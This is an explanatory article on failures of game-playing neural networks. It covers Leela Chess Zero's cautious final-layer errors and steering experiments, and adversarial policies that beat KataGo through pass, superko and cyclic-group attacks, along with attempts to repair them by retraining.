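Because the network so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a safety prior, a learned tendency to prefer safe play. (Whether such a tendency amounts to a rival goal is a separate question.) To look for it, they used Stockfish 8's scores for each side's king safety and threats. For a concept $c$, they measured how much a layer's preferred moves tend to change the score:

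$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives move $m$ after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the score if the player makes that move. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5 points.

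Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift happens in the same layers as the mistakes, which fits the theory but doesn't show that the shift causes them.

The researchers therefore changed the preference directly, by steering. From 10,000 positions in ordinary games, none of them chosen as puzzles, they calculated the average direction $v$ in which to change a layer's activations $h$ so as to strengthen the final output's preference for a concept. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations on every square:

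$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average size of the layer's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference.

The best setting, $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had missed and missed 129 that it had solved. Because the researchers had chosen the setting using these puzzles, they also tried it on the forgotten puzzles from the filtered set, leaving out 53 that were in both sets. It recovered 71.7% of them, far more than random directions did.

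This is good evidence that changing the network's caution changes its answers. But with the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the setting does more than restore answers that the late layers had removed. Puzzles nearly always reward sharp moves, so a network that sacrifices more readily would score better on them even if caution had played no part in its original errors.

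The researchers considered a version of this objection, that steering might work just by promoting captures, checks and sacrifices. The right first move is one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Concepts that were better at picking out such moves tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. However, three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked slightly better. So move types seem to explain only part of the effect.

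Steering the network at layer 2 to favour attacks on the enemy king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. In these puzzles, the probabilities in the middle layers hardly changed, and about three-quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds came in the final layer. The early steering apparently made the final layer less likely to override the right move, rather than helping the earlier layers find it. The researchers still don't know which parts of the final layer produce the caution, or how.

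### What would training have asked for?

If the training search itself favored the quiet moves, the policy head would be correctly matching its training target, and the problem would be in the objective.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings that produced the network's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the logit-lens reading after layer 13 was closer to this distribution of visits, which is the training target, than the final output was. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the correct move. They therefore blame the network rather than its training objective.

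They are right about the target for each position. But training minimizes the average loss over the positions that actually occur, and these puzzles probably never did, so getting them right would have done little to lower the loss. If safe moves are usually best in self-play games, training will produce a general preference for them, because that preference lowers the average loss. The test also has a small mismatch. According to Jenner and colleagues, this network learned from games played by an earlier one, whose search might have divided its visits somewhat differently.

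The last layer also improves play overall, adding about 600 Elo points in the tournament. Among the solved puzzles, the network that stops after layer 13 gets the first move right 76.7% of the time, so layer 14 corrects about 5,500 puzzles. It turns a right first move into a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. The full network still does better across the two sets combined, and its advantage is presumably larger in ordinary positions, because sacrifices are rarely correct there.

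Search recovers nearly all of the forgotten moves, as the researchers found when they ran Leela with its normal playing settings. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the program played the correct first move:

| Visits allowed | Policy from the full network | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
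| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle, which is one that the full network gets wrong. The other rows show that the program needs more search to find these wins because the last layer favors cautious moves, but it rarely needs much more. The full network failed at every search budget on only 71 of the 8,648 puzzles. On the solved puzzles, the version that reads its policy from layer 13 reached 98.6% with eight visits, so the last layer's advantage there also nearly disappears once the program searches.

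The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, including smaller ones and ones from other generations. They ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on only one network, so caution may not explain the forgotten puzzles in the others. Lin and colleagues' mate-in-one example suggests that BT4, a newer network, can make a similar mistake, but it is a single position.

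## Which rules was KataGo playing by when it passed and lost?

Sandmann and colleagues found Leela's mistakes by sorting through existing puzzles. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent to steer KataGo into positions it plays badly. Their first successful opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and some Go players objected that KataGo had really won those games.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

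An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. Wang and colleagues started from KataGo's training code and changed the games, the search and the order of opponents.

The adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from the positions where it was to move. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of every game, but doing that here would partly teach the adversary to imitate the player it is meant to exploit.

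An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply it can find. The adversary's search gets the reply from KataGo's network, by drawing a move at random from the policy head's probabilities. Suppose a plan wins if KataGo makes a certain blunder and loses otherwise, and the policy head gives the blunder a probability of 70%. The adversary's search then values the plan at

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

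An ordinary search would find the reply that refutes the plan and rate it close to −1.

This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. The researchers built a stronger but slower version that runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, so the computation required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. Neither version requires access to KataGo's parameters, only the ability to run the network on any chosen position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

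The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game to the latest KataGo, so the researchers trained it against increasingly strong versions. The first came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to a later version whenever it was winning more than half its games. There were six versions in all, none using search. The adversary could learn even from lost games because it kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as who owns each point at the end.

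The adversary's network has 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it attacked. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, includes two games in which Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beats it by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

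### Two ways to count a finished board

According to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts the points a player surrounds plus the stones they have captured. Most other rules use area scoring, which counts occupied points instead of captured stones. Under both systems, human players remove dead stones by agreement, and if they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee.

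The Tromp-Taylor rules use area scoring without having the players agree on which stones are dead. After two passes in a row, every stone on the board counts as alive and scores a point for its owner. An empty region scores for a player only if it borders that player's stones and no enemy stones. One hopeless stone can therefore stop the opponent from scoring the empty region around it.

A player can easily prevent this by capturing the hopeless stones before passing. Under area scoring, these captures don't lower the player's score, because a point in their own territory is worth the same whether it is empty or holds one of their stones. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Wu, writing as lightvector, gives this as the reason area scoring suits computer training. Programs can capture all the dead stones without changing the result, and code can then score the board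 automatically.

KataGo's self-play makes one exception to the literal count. According to KataGo's published rules, before the code counts the board, it removes enemy stones from territory enclosed by pass-alive groups, which are groups the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. The territory must be fairly tight, with at most one point that isn't next to the enclosing groups. Wang and colleagues scored their games in the same way.

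### A game that KataGo passed and lost

In the sample game, the adversary plays Black. It builds a secure territory in one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them. The adversary passes too, and the game ends.

Suppose that the final board has 26 black stones and 50 empty points in the corner. The rest of the board has 65 white stones, 40 scattered black stones and 180 empty points, all in regions that border both colours. Komi is 6.5, as in the researchers' games. The two ways of counting give opposite results:

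| | After removing the 40 dead stones | Tromp-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26 + 50 = 76 | 26 + 40 + 50 = 116 |
| White | 65 + 40 + 180 + 6.5 = 291.5 | 65 + 6.5 = 71.5 |
| Result | White wins by 215.5 | Black wins by 44.5 |

One more white stone in Black's corner, even a dead one, would also reverse the Tromp-Taylor result. The corner's empty points would then border both colours and count for neither side. Each side would have 66 stones, and White would win by komi. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, made the same point about the sample game in a Reddit thread started by xutw21.

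The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. In another 250 games, examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. In fact, it was one move from losing, by an average of 86 points.

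To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When neither version used search, the restricted KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one, so the restriction hardly changed its strength otherwise.

But the restriction created a different weakness. In a position called a seki, each player has stones that the other can capture only if their owner moves there first, so both players should leave the area alone. If no useful moves remain elsewhere, the right move is to pass. The restricted KataGo couldn't pass, so it played into the seki and lost its stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions deliberately. (Further training against the restricted version also produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing.)

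Some far simpler opponents could also beat KataGo when it played without search. The version from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random and passed whenever that would win. The latest version, playing Black, lost 45% of its games to an opponent that mostly filled in the edge of the board. These simple attacks rarely worked once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

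### How a little search stops the attack

With eight visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of its games to the adversary's standard search and 88% to the slower search, which predicts KataGo's replies more accurately. With 16 visits, it lost 8% to the slower search, and with 32 or more the adversary couldn't exploit it. The network alone plays about as well as a weak professional, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs around 128 visits to be superhuman, so the pass attack never worked against it at superhuman strength.

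Search helps if it tries the second pass, because the coded rules then score the board, but a few visits may not be enough to get there. Suppose that after KataGo passes, the policy head gives the opponent's most likely reply a probability of 50% and a second pass 5%, and the value head rates all the replies as equally hopeless for the opponent. Under the search formula in Wu's paper, which rates untried moves lower, the search would try the second pass only after 22 visits to that position. The coded rules would then end the game and score it as a loss for KataGo.

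### The objection that KataGo had really won

Any human looking at the final board would say that KataGo had won, so many commenters on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of the attack, considered the result a trick of the scoring. Some thought that KataGo had trained under one set of rules and lost under another. One commenter, ChristianKl, called KataGo's behaviour a success for alignment, because the program played the way its human users want even when this lost the game on a technicality.

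One of the researchers replied that the adversary and KataGo had both trained under the rules used to score the games. KataGo removes dead stones only from pass-alive territory, and the territory in the sample games didn't qualify. None of the area-scoring rules that KataGo had ever supported would have given it the win. A Go player who had raised the objection withdrew it after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

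KataGo has optional settings for playing with people, including one that makes it pass sooner when the game looks finished. Wang and colleagues turned these off, and ran most of their games with a command that doesn't support them. David Wu told them that games under their exact rules made up a few percent of KataGo's training data, or perhaps 10–20% if one ignores differences that shouldn't affect this attack. No other combination of rules was more common.

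A LessWrong commenter quoted Wu's first reaction from a chat server. Wu had found that the adversary's positions made the network more likely to pass, but he couldn't get KataGo to pass in them when it used even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues later reported that Wu had independently confirmed the pass attack, though they don't say how much search he used. According to another comment, he wasn't worried about the weakness because it appears only in artificial positions and search fixes it.

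Another critic accepted the result but didn't think it was new, since textbooks already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers answered that most of the machine learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail.

The researchers are right about the rules. The stronger criticism is that the policy head's job is to suggest moves for the search, so a weakness that disappears with 32 visits hardly matters to someone using KataGo, though it does matter for judging what the network learned about winning.

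### Which rule had the network learned?

In Wu's original paper, the inputs to KataGo's network include komi, the rule on repeated positions, whether players may capture their own stones, which of the last five moves were passes, and a map of each player's pass-alive areas. Later versions add inputs for other rules, including whether the game uses area or territory scoring. So in the adversary's games, the network had information about the scoring rule and which territory was secure.

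For most of a game, the predicted winner is the same under human scoring and Tromp-Taylor scoring. A player with a large territory can capture the dead stones inside it without losing points and win under either rule. The difference matters when a player passes first, because the opponent can then end the game by passing too.

In the 247 lost games, KataGo's last move was presumably that pass, and its value head still predicted an almost certain win. That prediction would be correct if the players were going to remove the dead stones, but it was badly wrong under Tromp-Taylor rules. This suggests the network learned the human rule.

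But there are several reasons to doubt this. The area-scored games in its training never removed dead stones from insecure territory, and the training search used enough visits to find the opponent's second pass. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary's games were too different from KataGo's self-play. A strong player has little reason to scatter hopeless stones, so KataGo may rarely have faced this situation in training.

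The adversary's network learned to predict the results of these games accurately. It estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% across the 250 games, and it won 98.8% of them. The researchers report a mean squared error of 3.18 for its predictions and 49,742 for KataGo's. If these refer to the final score, the typical error was about 2 points for the adversary and 220 for KataGo. A network much smaller than KataGo's can therefore learn to judge such positions if it sees enough of them.

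Two features of KataGo's training may also have encouraged it to pass. Wu's code slightly favours passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score. Under KataGo's version of territory scoring, two passes don't end the game but start cleanup phases, in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. The network therefore trained on some games where passing with dead stones on the board was safe and others where it could lose, and it had to use the rule inputs to tell them apart. It may have done this badly in unfamiliar positions. Wang and colleagues played all their evaluation games under one set of rules, so their results can't confirm that the network confused the two. One could test this by giving the network the same board under both territory and area scoring and comparing how likely it is to pass.

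The whole program was playing by Tromp-Taylor rules, because it stopped passing once its search found that passing would lose. This also counts against ChristianKl's interpretation, since a program that preferred the human rule would still have passed. The network probably hadn't learned the human rule as a separate goal. It seems to have learned when passing is usually safe, without learning to check for the rare positions where it isn't.

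### Gifts that KataGo can't take back

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack that depends on a rule, but this one works even when KataGo uses enough search to be superhuman. The researchers trained the adversary against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, starting from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. With 6% of the computation used to train that KataGo network, the adversary won 91% of games against it at 512 visits per move, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers considered the network superhuman.

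The attack uses the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo has a single stone in a tight space and adds a second one beside it, although this gains nothing. The adversary captures both by placing one stone. The rule forbids KataGo from capturing that stone in return, because doing so would restore the board position from before KataGo added its second stone.

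Losing two stones normally matters little to a player who is far ahead, but the adversary sets up this capture to save a whole group. A group is safe once it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The space left by the captured stones gives a nearly dead group its second eye.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. It did so again at move 344, and the adversary captured them and made a second eye, saving a large group at the top of the board. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and fell behind, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

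Both Tseng and colleagues and Wu note that KataGo's input marks moves that are illegal under the superko rule. These marks are of limited help because they cover only the current position, and when KataGo offers the gift, its recapture is still two moves away. The network or the search has to predict that the recapture will be illegal. The coded rules would reject the recapture if the search reached it, but KataGo usually made the mistake even with 512 visits.

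KataGo also trained with three different rules on repetition, and the recapture is normally illegal under only one of them. The simple ko rule forbids a player only from immediately undoing the opponent's last move. Situational superko forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move, and after this recapture it would be the other player's turn. Positional superko, which applied in these games, forbids the repetition whoever is to move. (According to KataGo's current rules, many Chinese tournaments avoid the problem by banning this kind of sequence altogether.)

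The network might therefore have learned from games under the other two rules that such gifts do little harm. This could explain why it underestimates the danger, but not why it offers the stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift wouldn't help KataGo even without a superko rule. If KataGo could recapture, it would restore the old position with the adversary to move, so it would gain no more than by passing.

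Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned to use the attack himself and beat KataGo running at one visit per move. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift, and kept his groups solid so that KataGo would have few threats. A threat could let KataGo recapture legally, because once its opponent answered, the board would have changed and the recapture would no longer repeat an earlier position.

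Several human attempts against KataGo at 256 and 512 visits failed because it never offered the stones. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary may also have learned to balance the value of moves across the whole board, so that KataGo rates no other move much higher than offering the stones but doesn't search the area closely enough to find the danger. People would find it hard to control the position so precisely.

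## Why does KataGo lose large rings of stones, and has retraining cured it?

Wang and colleagues had already found a more serious weakness than the gift attack. Their cyclic attack makes KataGo lose a cyclic group, which is a connected ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones. The attack won most of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. A human expert learned it by studying game records.

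The adversary learned the attack after the researchers barred KataGo from passing early. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, roughly a hundred times as much as the pass attack needed.

### How KataGo loses a ring

The adversary first places a group of stones in an open part of the board. KataGo builds around the group to capture it, and the surrounding stones gradually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. According to the researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its stones during this time but doesn't take them.

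A ring is a single group, so all its stones share the same liberties, some inside the ring and some outside. When the adversary fills the last liberty, it captures the whole ring and rescues its own stones in the middle. A ring with two eyes would be safe, but the rings KataGo loses have one eye or none.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game that a later version of the adversary won against KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary set up a group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo had loosely surrounded it. KataGo then completed its ring around the group while the adversary surrounded the ring. At move 210, KataGo could still have saved the ring, for example by connecting at the point where the adversary played next, but it played elsewhere. The adversary captured the ring on move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

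The end of such a game is a race to capture. Suppose the ring has five liberties left, the stones inside it have four, none of these liberties are shared, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo can fill four liberties before the adversary fills five, so it wins the race if it starts now. If the ring has $R$ liberties and the stones inside have $I$, KataGo wins when it moves first and

$$I \le R$$

Each time KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary fills another liberty and $R$ falls by one. With $R = 5$ and $I = 4$, KataGo can play elsewhere once and still win the race, but not twice. Real races are more complicated, because groups often share liberties or have an eye, and KataGo may be able to capture some of the outer stones instead. But KataGo typically loses by playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring.

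### More search helps, but not enough

The table gives results against KataGo's strongest network in 2022, without the rule against early passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million, a single move takes over an hour even on an expensive home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at a million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between those two rows could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that. Search protects KataGo somewhat, but not at any level people use in practice.

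KataGo's search can miss the danger in this race because the loss may lie beyond the positions the search reaches, like the mate in three that AlphaZero's search could miss. KataGo's last chance to save the ring comes when the ring and the stones inside it have four liberties each. If KataGo plays elsewhere then, the adversary completes the capture on the eighth half-move, counting KataGo's mistake as the first. In one game in *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary made sure its outer groups had plenty of liberties. The researchers think this may matter because KataGo then has to look further ahead to find the danger in time.

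The adversary doesn't need deep search, and its results were best with 128 to 600 visits. It is still bad at ordinary Go, so it has no other way to win when the ring survives. In ten sample games in *Cyclic attack* against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### People can use it, and other programs have the same weakness

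Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in more than 90% of games, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

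Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary had never played either program, and its search modelled both as KataGo. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the world's top 250. The researcher, a weak amateur, could beat the adversary. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

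Wu also checked test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method. All three misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo did, so the weakness can't be peculiar to one program's code or one training run. Wu thinks the adversary wins less often against other programs mostly because it trained only against KataGo.

### What KataGo's network predicts during the attack

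In games that the adversary wins, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until late in the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games, the estimate swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

KataGo's confidence is mistaken for only part of this time. It usually has a large lead, and it would still win with correct play until its last chance to save the ring. In the game above, the ring was beyond saving only from move 210 to move 217. KataGo's estimate is also meant to predict the result of a game against another copy of KataGo, which would probably not have attacked the ring. But against this opponent the prediction is badly wrong long before the capture, and a player who understood the danger would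 have defended the ring much earlier.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network. They took a position with a cyclic group, changed one stone to break the ring, and compared the network's activations on the two boards. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels (separate maps of activations across the board) differed sharply at layer 26.

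The researchers also ran the original position through a KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions. At this layer, its activations differed from the older network's in much the same channels that changed when the ring was broken, and in a similar way. These channels are therefore a good place to look for the fault, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute. The researchers would have more direct evidence if changing only those channels made KataGo defend its ring.

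### Wu's hypothesis: the network counts the same liberties twice

Wu has proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's network moves information around the board. The network he described is convolutional, so each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points, although some parts also summarize the whole board. Information about a distant stone has to travel from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of layers.

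A network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Number the stones in order and let stone $i$ have $\ell_i$ liberties of its own. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the total that the stone before it passed on:

$$m_i(t+1) = \ell_i + m_{i-1}(t)$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the total that stone $i$ passes on after $t$ steps, starting from zero. In a line of stones, the first stone receives nothing, so the total at the far end stops growing once it reaches the true number of liberties, $L$. In a ring of $n$ stones, the first stone receives the last stone's total, so the total is $L$ after $n$ steps, $2L$ after $2n$ steps, and keeps growing until the layers run out.

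In the race above, counting around the ring twice would give it ten liberties instead of five, and KataGo would seem to have six spare moves instead of one. A player who doubled the count on every turn would start the race only when the ring had two real liberties left, two turns before losing it. This fits the late collapse of KataGo's estimates, but so would any other explanation in which the network overrates rings.

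To count correctly, the network has to keep track of which points it has already included, which takes more of its capacity. Wu compares the mistake to a common bug in code that follows connections from point to point without recording where it has been. Such code works until the connections form a loop. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause KataGo no trouble, because a few layers can recognize the whole shape and it comes up in nearly every game.

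Wu estimates that large rings in real danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the news. Even when a large ring forms, the faulty count often leads to the right verdict, because many rings are safe anyway, as Wu points out in a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. Some empty points that look like eyes are normally worthless, because the opponent can capture part of the stones around them. On a ring, those stones may also connect the long way round, which can turn the false eyes into real ones.

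The best evidence for Wu's account comes from positions he edited. He took boards that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while leaving the enclosed stones surrounded, and the error consistently disappeared. This happened whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the stones inside. One commenter doubted the theory because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his theory, since KataGo handles those problems until the surrounding stones form a large ring.

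These edits show that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice. A network that had seen too few rings to learn anything reliable about them would behave the same way. Wu said he had no direct evidence for the double count, and was "> 70% confident" in the broader explanation that a convolutional network and a shortage of examples together cause the problem. A probe trained to read liberty counts from ordinary groups could test the double count. If Wu is right, the probe's counts should be far too high for large rings and correct after a single stone breaks the ring.

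### Training on positions with rings

Wu began to repair KataGo in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He added other positions as players found new versions of the attack online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. About two months in, he reported that the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

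The original adversary soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, for about half as long as its original training, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the same basic attack.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on networks that had trained on rings for more than twice as long. They trained the adversary further against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and it won most games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which beat the network from May 2024. Its main new tactic was to make KataGo build a bigger ring.

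The table compares these results with those of two other defences, described below.

| Defended network | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 27% |
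| KataGo, May 2024 | Big-ring version | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks capture a ring. The KataGo rows can't show whether it became steadily harder or easier to beat, because each network faced a different adversary. The 17.5% figure also comes from only 40 games. Still, every repaired network lost a substantial share of its games to an adversary trained against it, even when the network used far more search than it needs to be superhuman.

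The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original network lost 97.3% of its games, and no adversary won that often against a repaired one. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary needed more training to gain each percentage point of win rate against the repaired network than against the original. They think that much more retraining of this kind could plausibly make attacks on KataGo eventually require too much compute to be practical.

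People could still beat the repaired networks too, though not always easily. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts before one of the newer versions of the attack worked against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the failed attempts, he surrounded the ring, but KataGo found the danger in time. He succeeded when his last threat both took away one of the ring's liberties and threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones, so the move would have looked natural for the tail alone. KataGo gave up the tail, missed its final chance to save the ring, and lost both.

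The big-ring attack was easier to copy. Pelrine failed only twice before he beat the same network at 4,096 visits. At move 142, KataGo made an eye for the ring, which was odd because there were still points to take elsewhere. It then let him wall the ring in. At move 232, it could have forced a standoff with one of his outer groups and gained time to capture another, but it missed the chance.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

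Hand-picked positions cover only the attacks that someone has already found, so Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary that kept adapting. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, then alternated for nine rounds between training the network to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved network. When the network was being trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo's official training devoted a far smaller share of its games to defence.

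Each defended network quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But after training again, the adversary usually found a version of the attack that worked. The ninth adversary, trained with 26% as much total computation as the ninth defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

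The researchers trained a new adversary against the final network. It started from an early version that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack, and it never played any of the intermediate networks. It still learned a cyclic attack, leaving many of its own stones one move from capture while KataGo forms a long, thin ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it already won more than 60% at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

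This adversary did much worse against deeper search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and training it further brought little improvement. The original adversary, by contrast, quickly began to win against deeper search once it could beat KataGo at low search. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo real protection against this attack at higher search, but the ninth adversary shows that the protection didn't extend to every version of the attack.

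Some of the attacks depended on details that a defender could easily change. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an adversary that passed on every turn before move 9. The researchers aren't sure why this helped, but suggest that it may have taken KataGo outside its training distribution. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing defeated the adversary. The researchers think they would have found a different attack if they had trained with the other setting.

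The attacks from all nine rounds look much alike to a human player. The rings differ in size and place, and the stones inside them form different shapes, but they are about equally hard to defend against. Amateurs can understand the danger from a single explanation, whereas a trained network that had lost thousands of rings could still lose a slightly different one.

### A transformer loses rings too

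If convolution were the only cause, a transformer should be safe, because any point on the board can take information directly from any other and the network doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. When Wu proposed his explanation, he said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. They rate it just short of superhuman at that setting. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, a version of that adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

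A Go program can therefore be vulnerable to the cyclic attack without a convolutional network. This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution, though convolution may still contribute. The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had much less training, about 560 processor-days compared with more than 15,000 for the 2022 KataGo network. The researchers say a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. In separate work they cite, a hybrid of the two designs judged a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes.

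The other part of Wu's explanation, that large rings are rare in self-play, could still be right. The transformer learned from its own self-play games, so it presumably saw large rings about as rarely as the other programs had.

### Why self-play leaves the gap

Self-play can remove weaknesses like this one, because an opponent can win by exploiting them and both sides then learn from the result. Some idealized forms of self-play are guaranteed to settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. That guarantee doesn't cover a program like KataGo, which explores only part of an enormous game and relies on a network to generalize from what it has seen.

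In self-play, both players use the same KataGo network, so they make the same mistakes. If the network rates an endangered ring as safe, it also rates attacking the ring as useless, so the opponent moves elsewhere. The ring survives and its owner often wins, so the result of the game supports the mistaken rating. KataGo would learn otherwise only if a random move or an unrelated fight led to the ring's capture. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

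Dangerous rings, like Leela's forgotten puzzles, are also too rare to have much effect on the training loss. The squared error of a single value prediction can't exceed 4, so if dangerous rings affected one training position in a thousand and the network got every one completely wrong, its average squared error would rise by only 0.004. Learning a general method for judging rings could reduce the error by no more than that, and would use capacity that could improve ordinary play. Wu took the rapid improvement after he added ring positions as a sign that they had previously made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of the training data.

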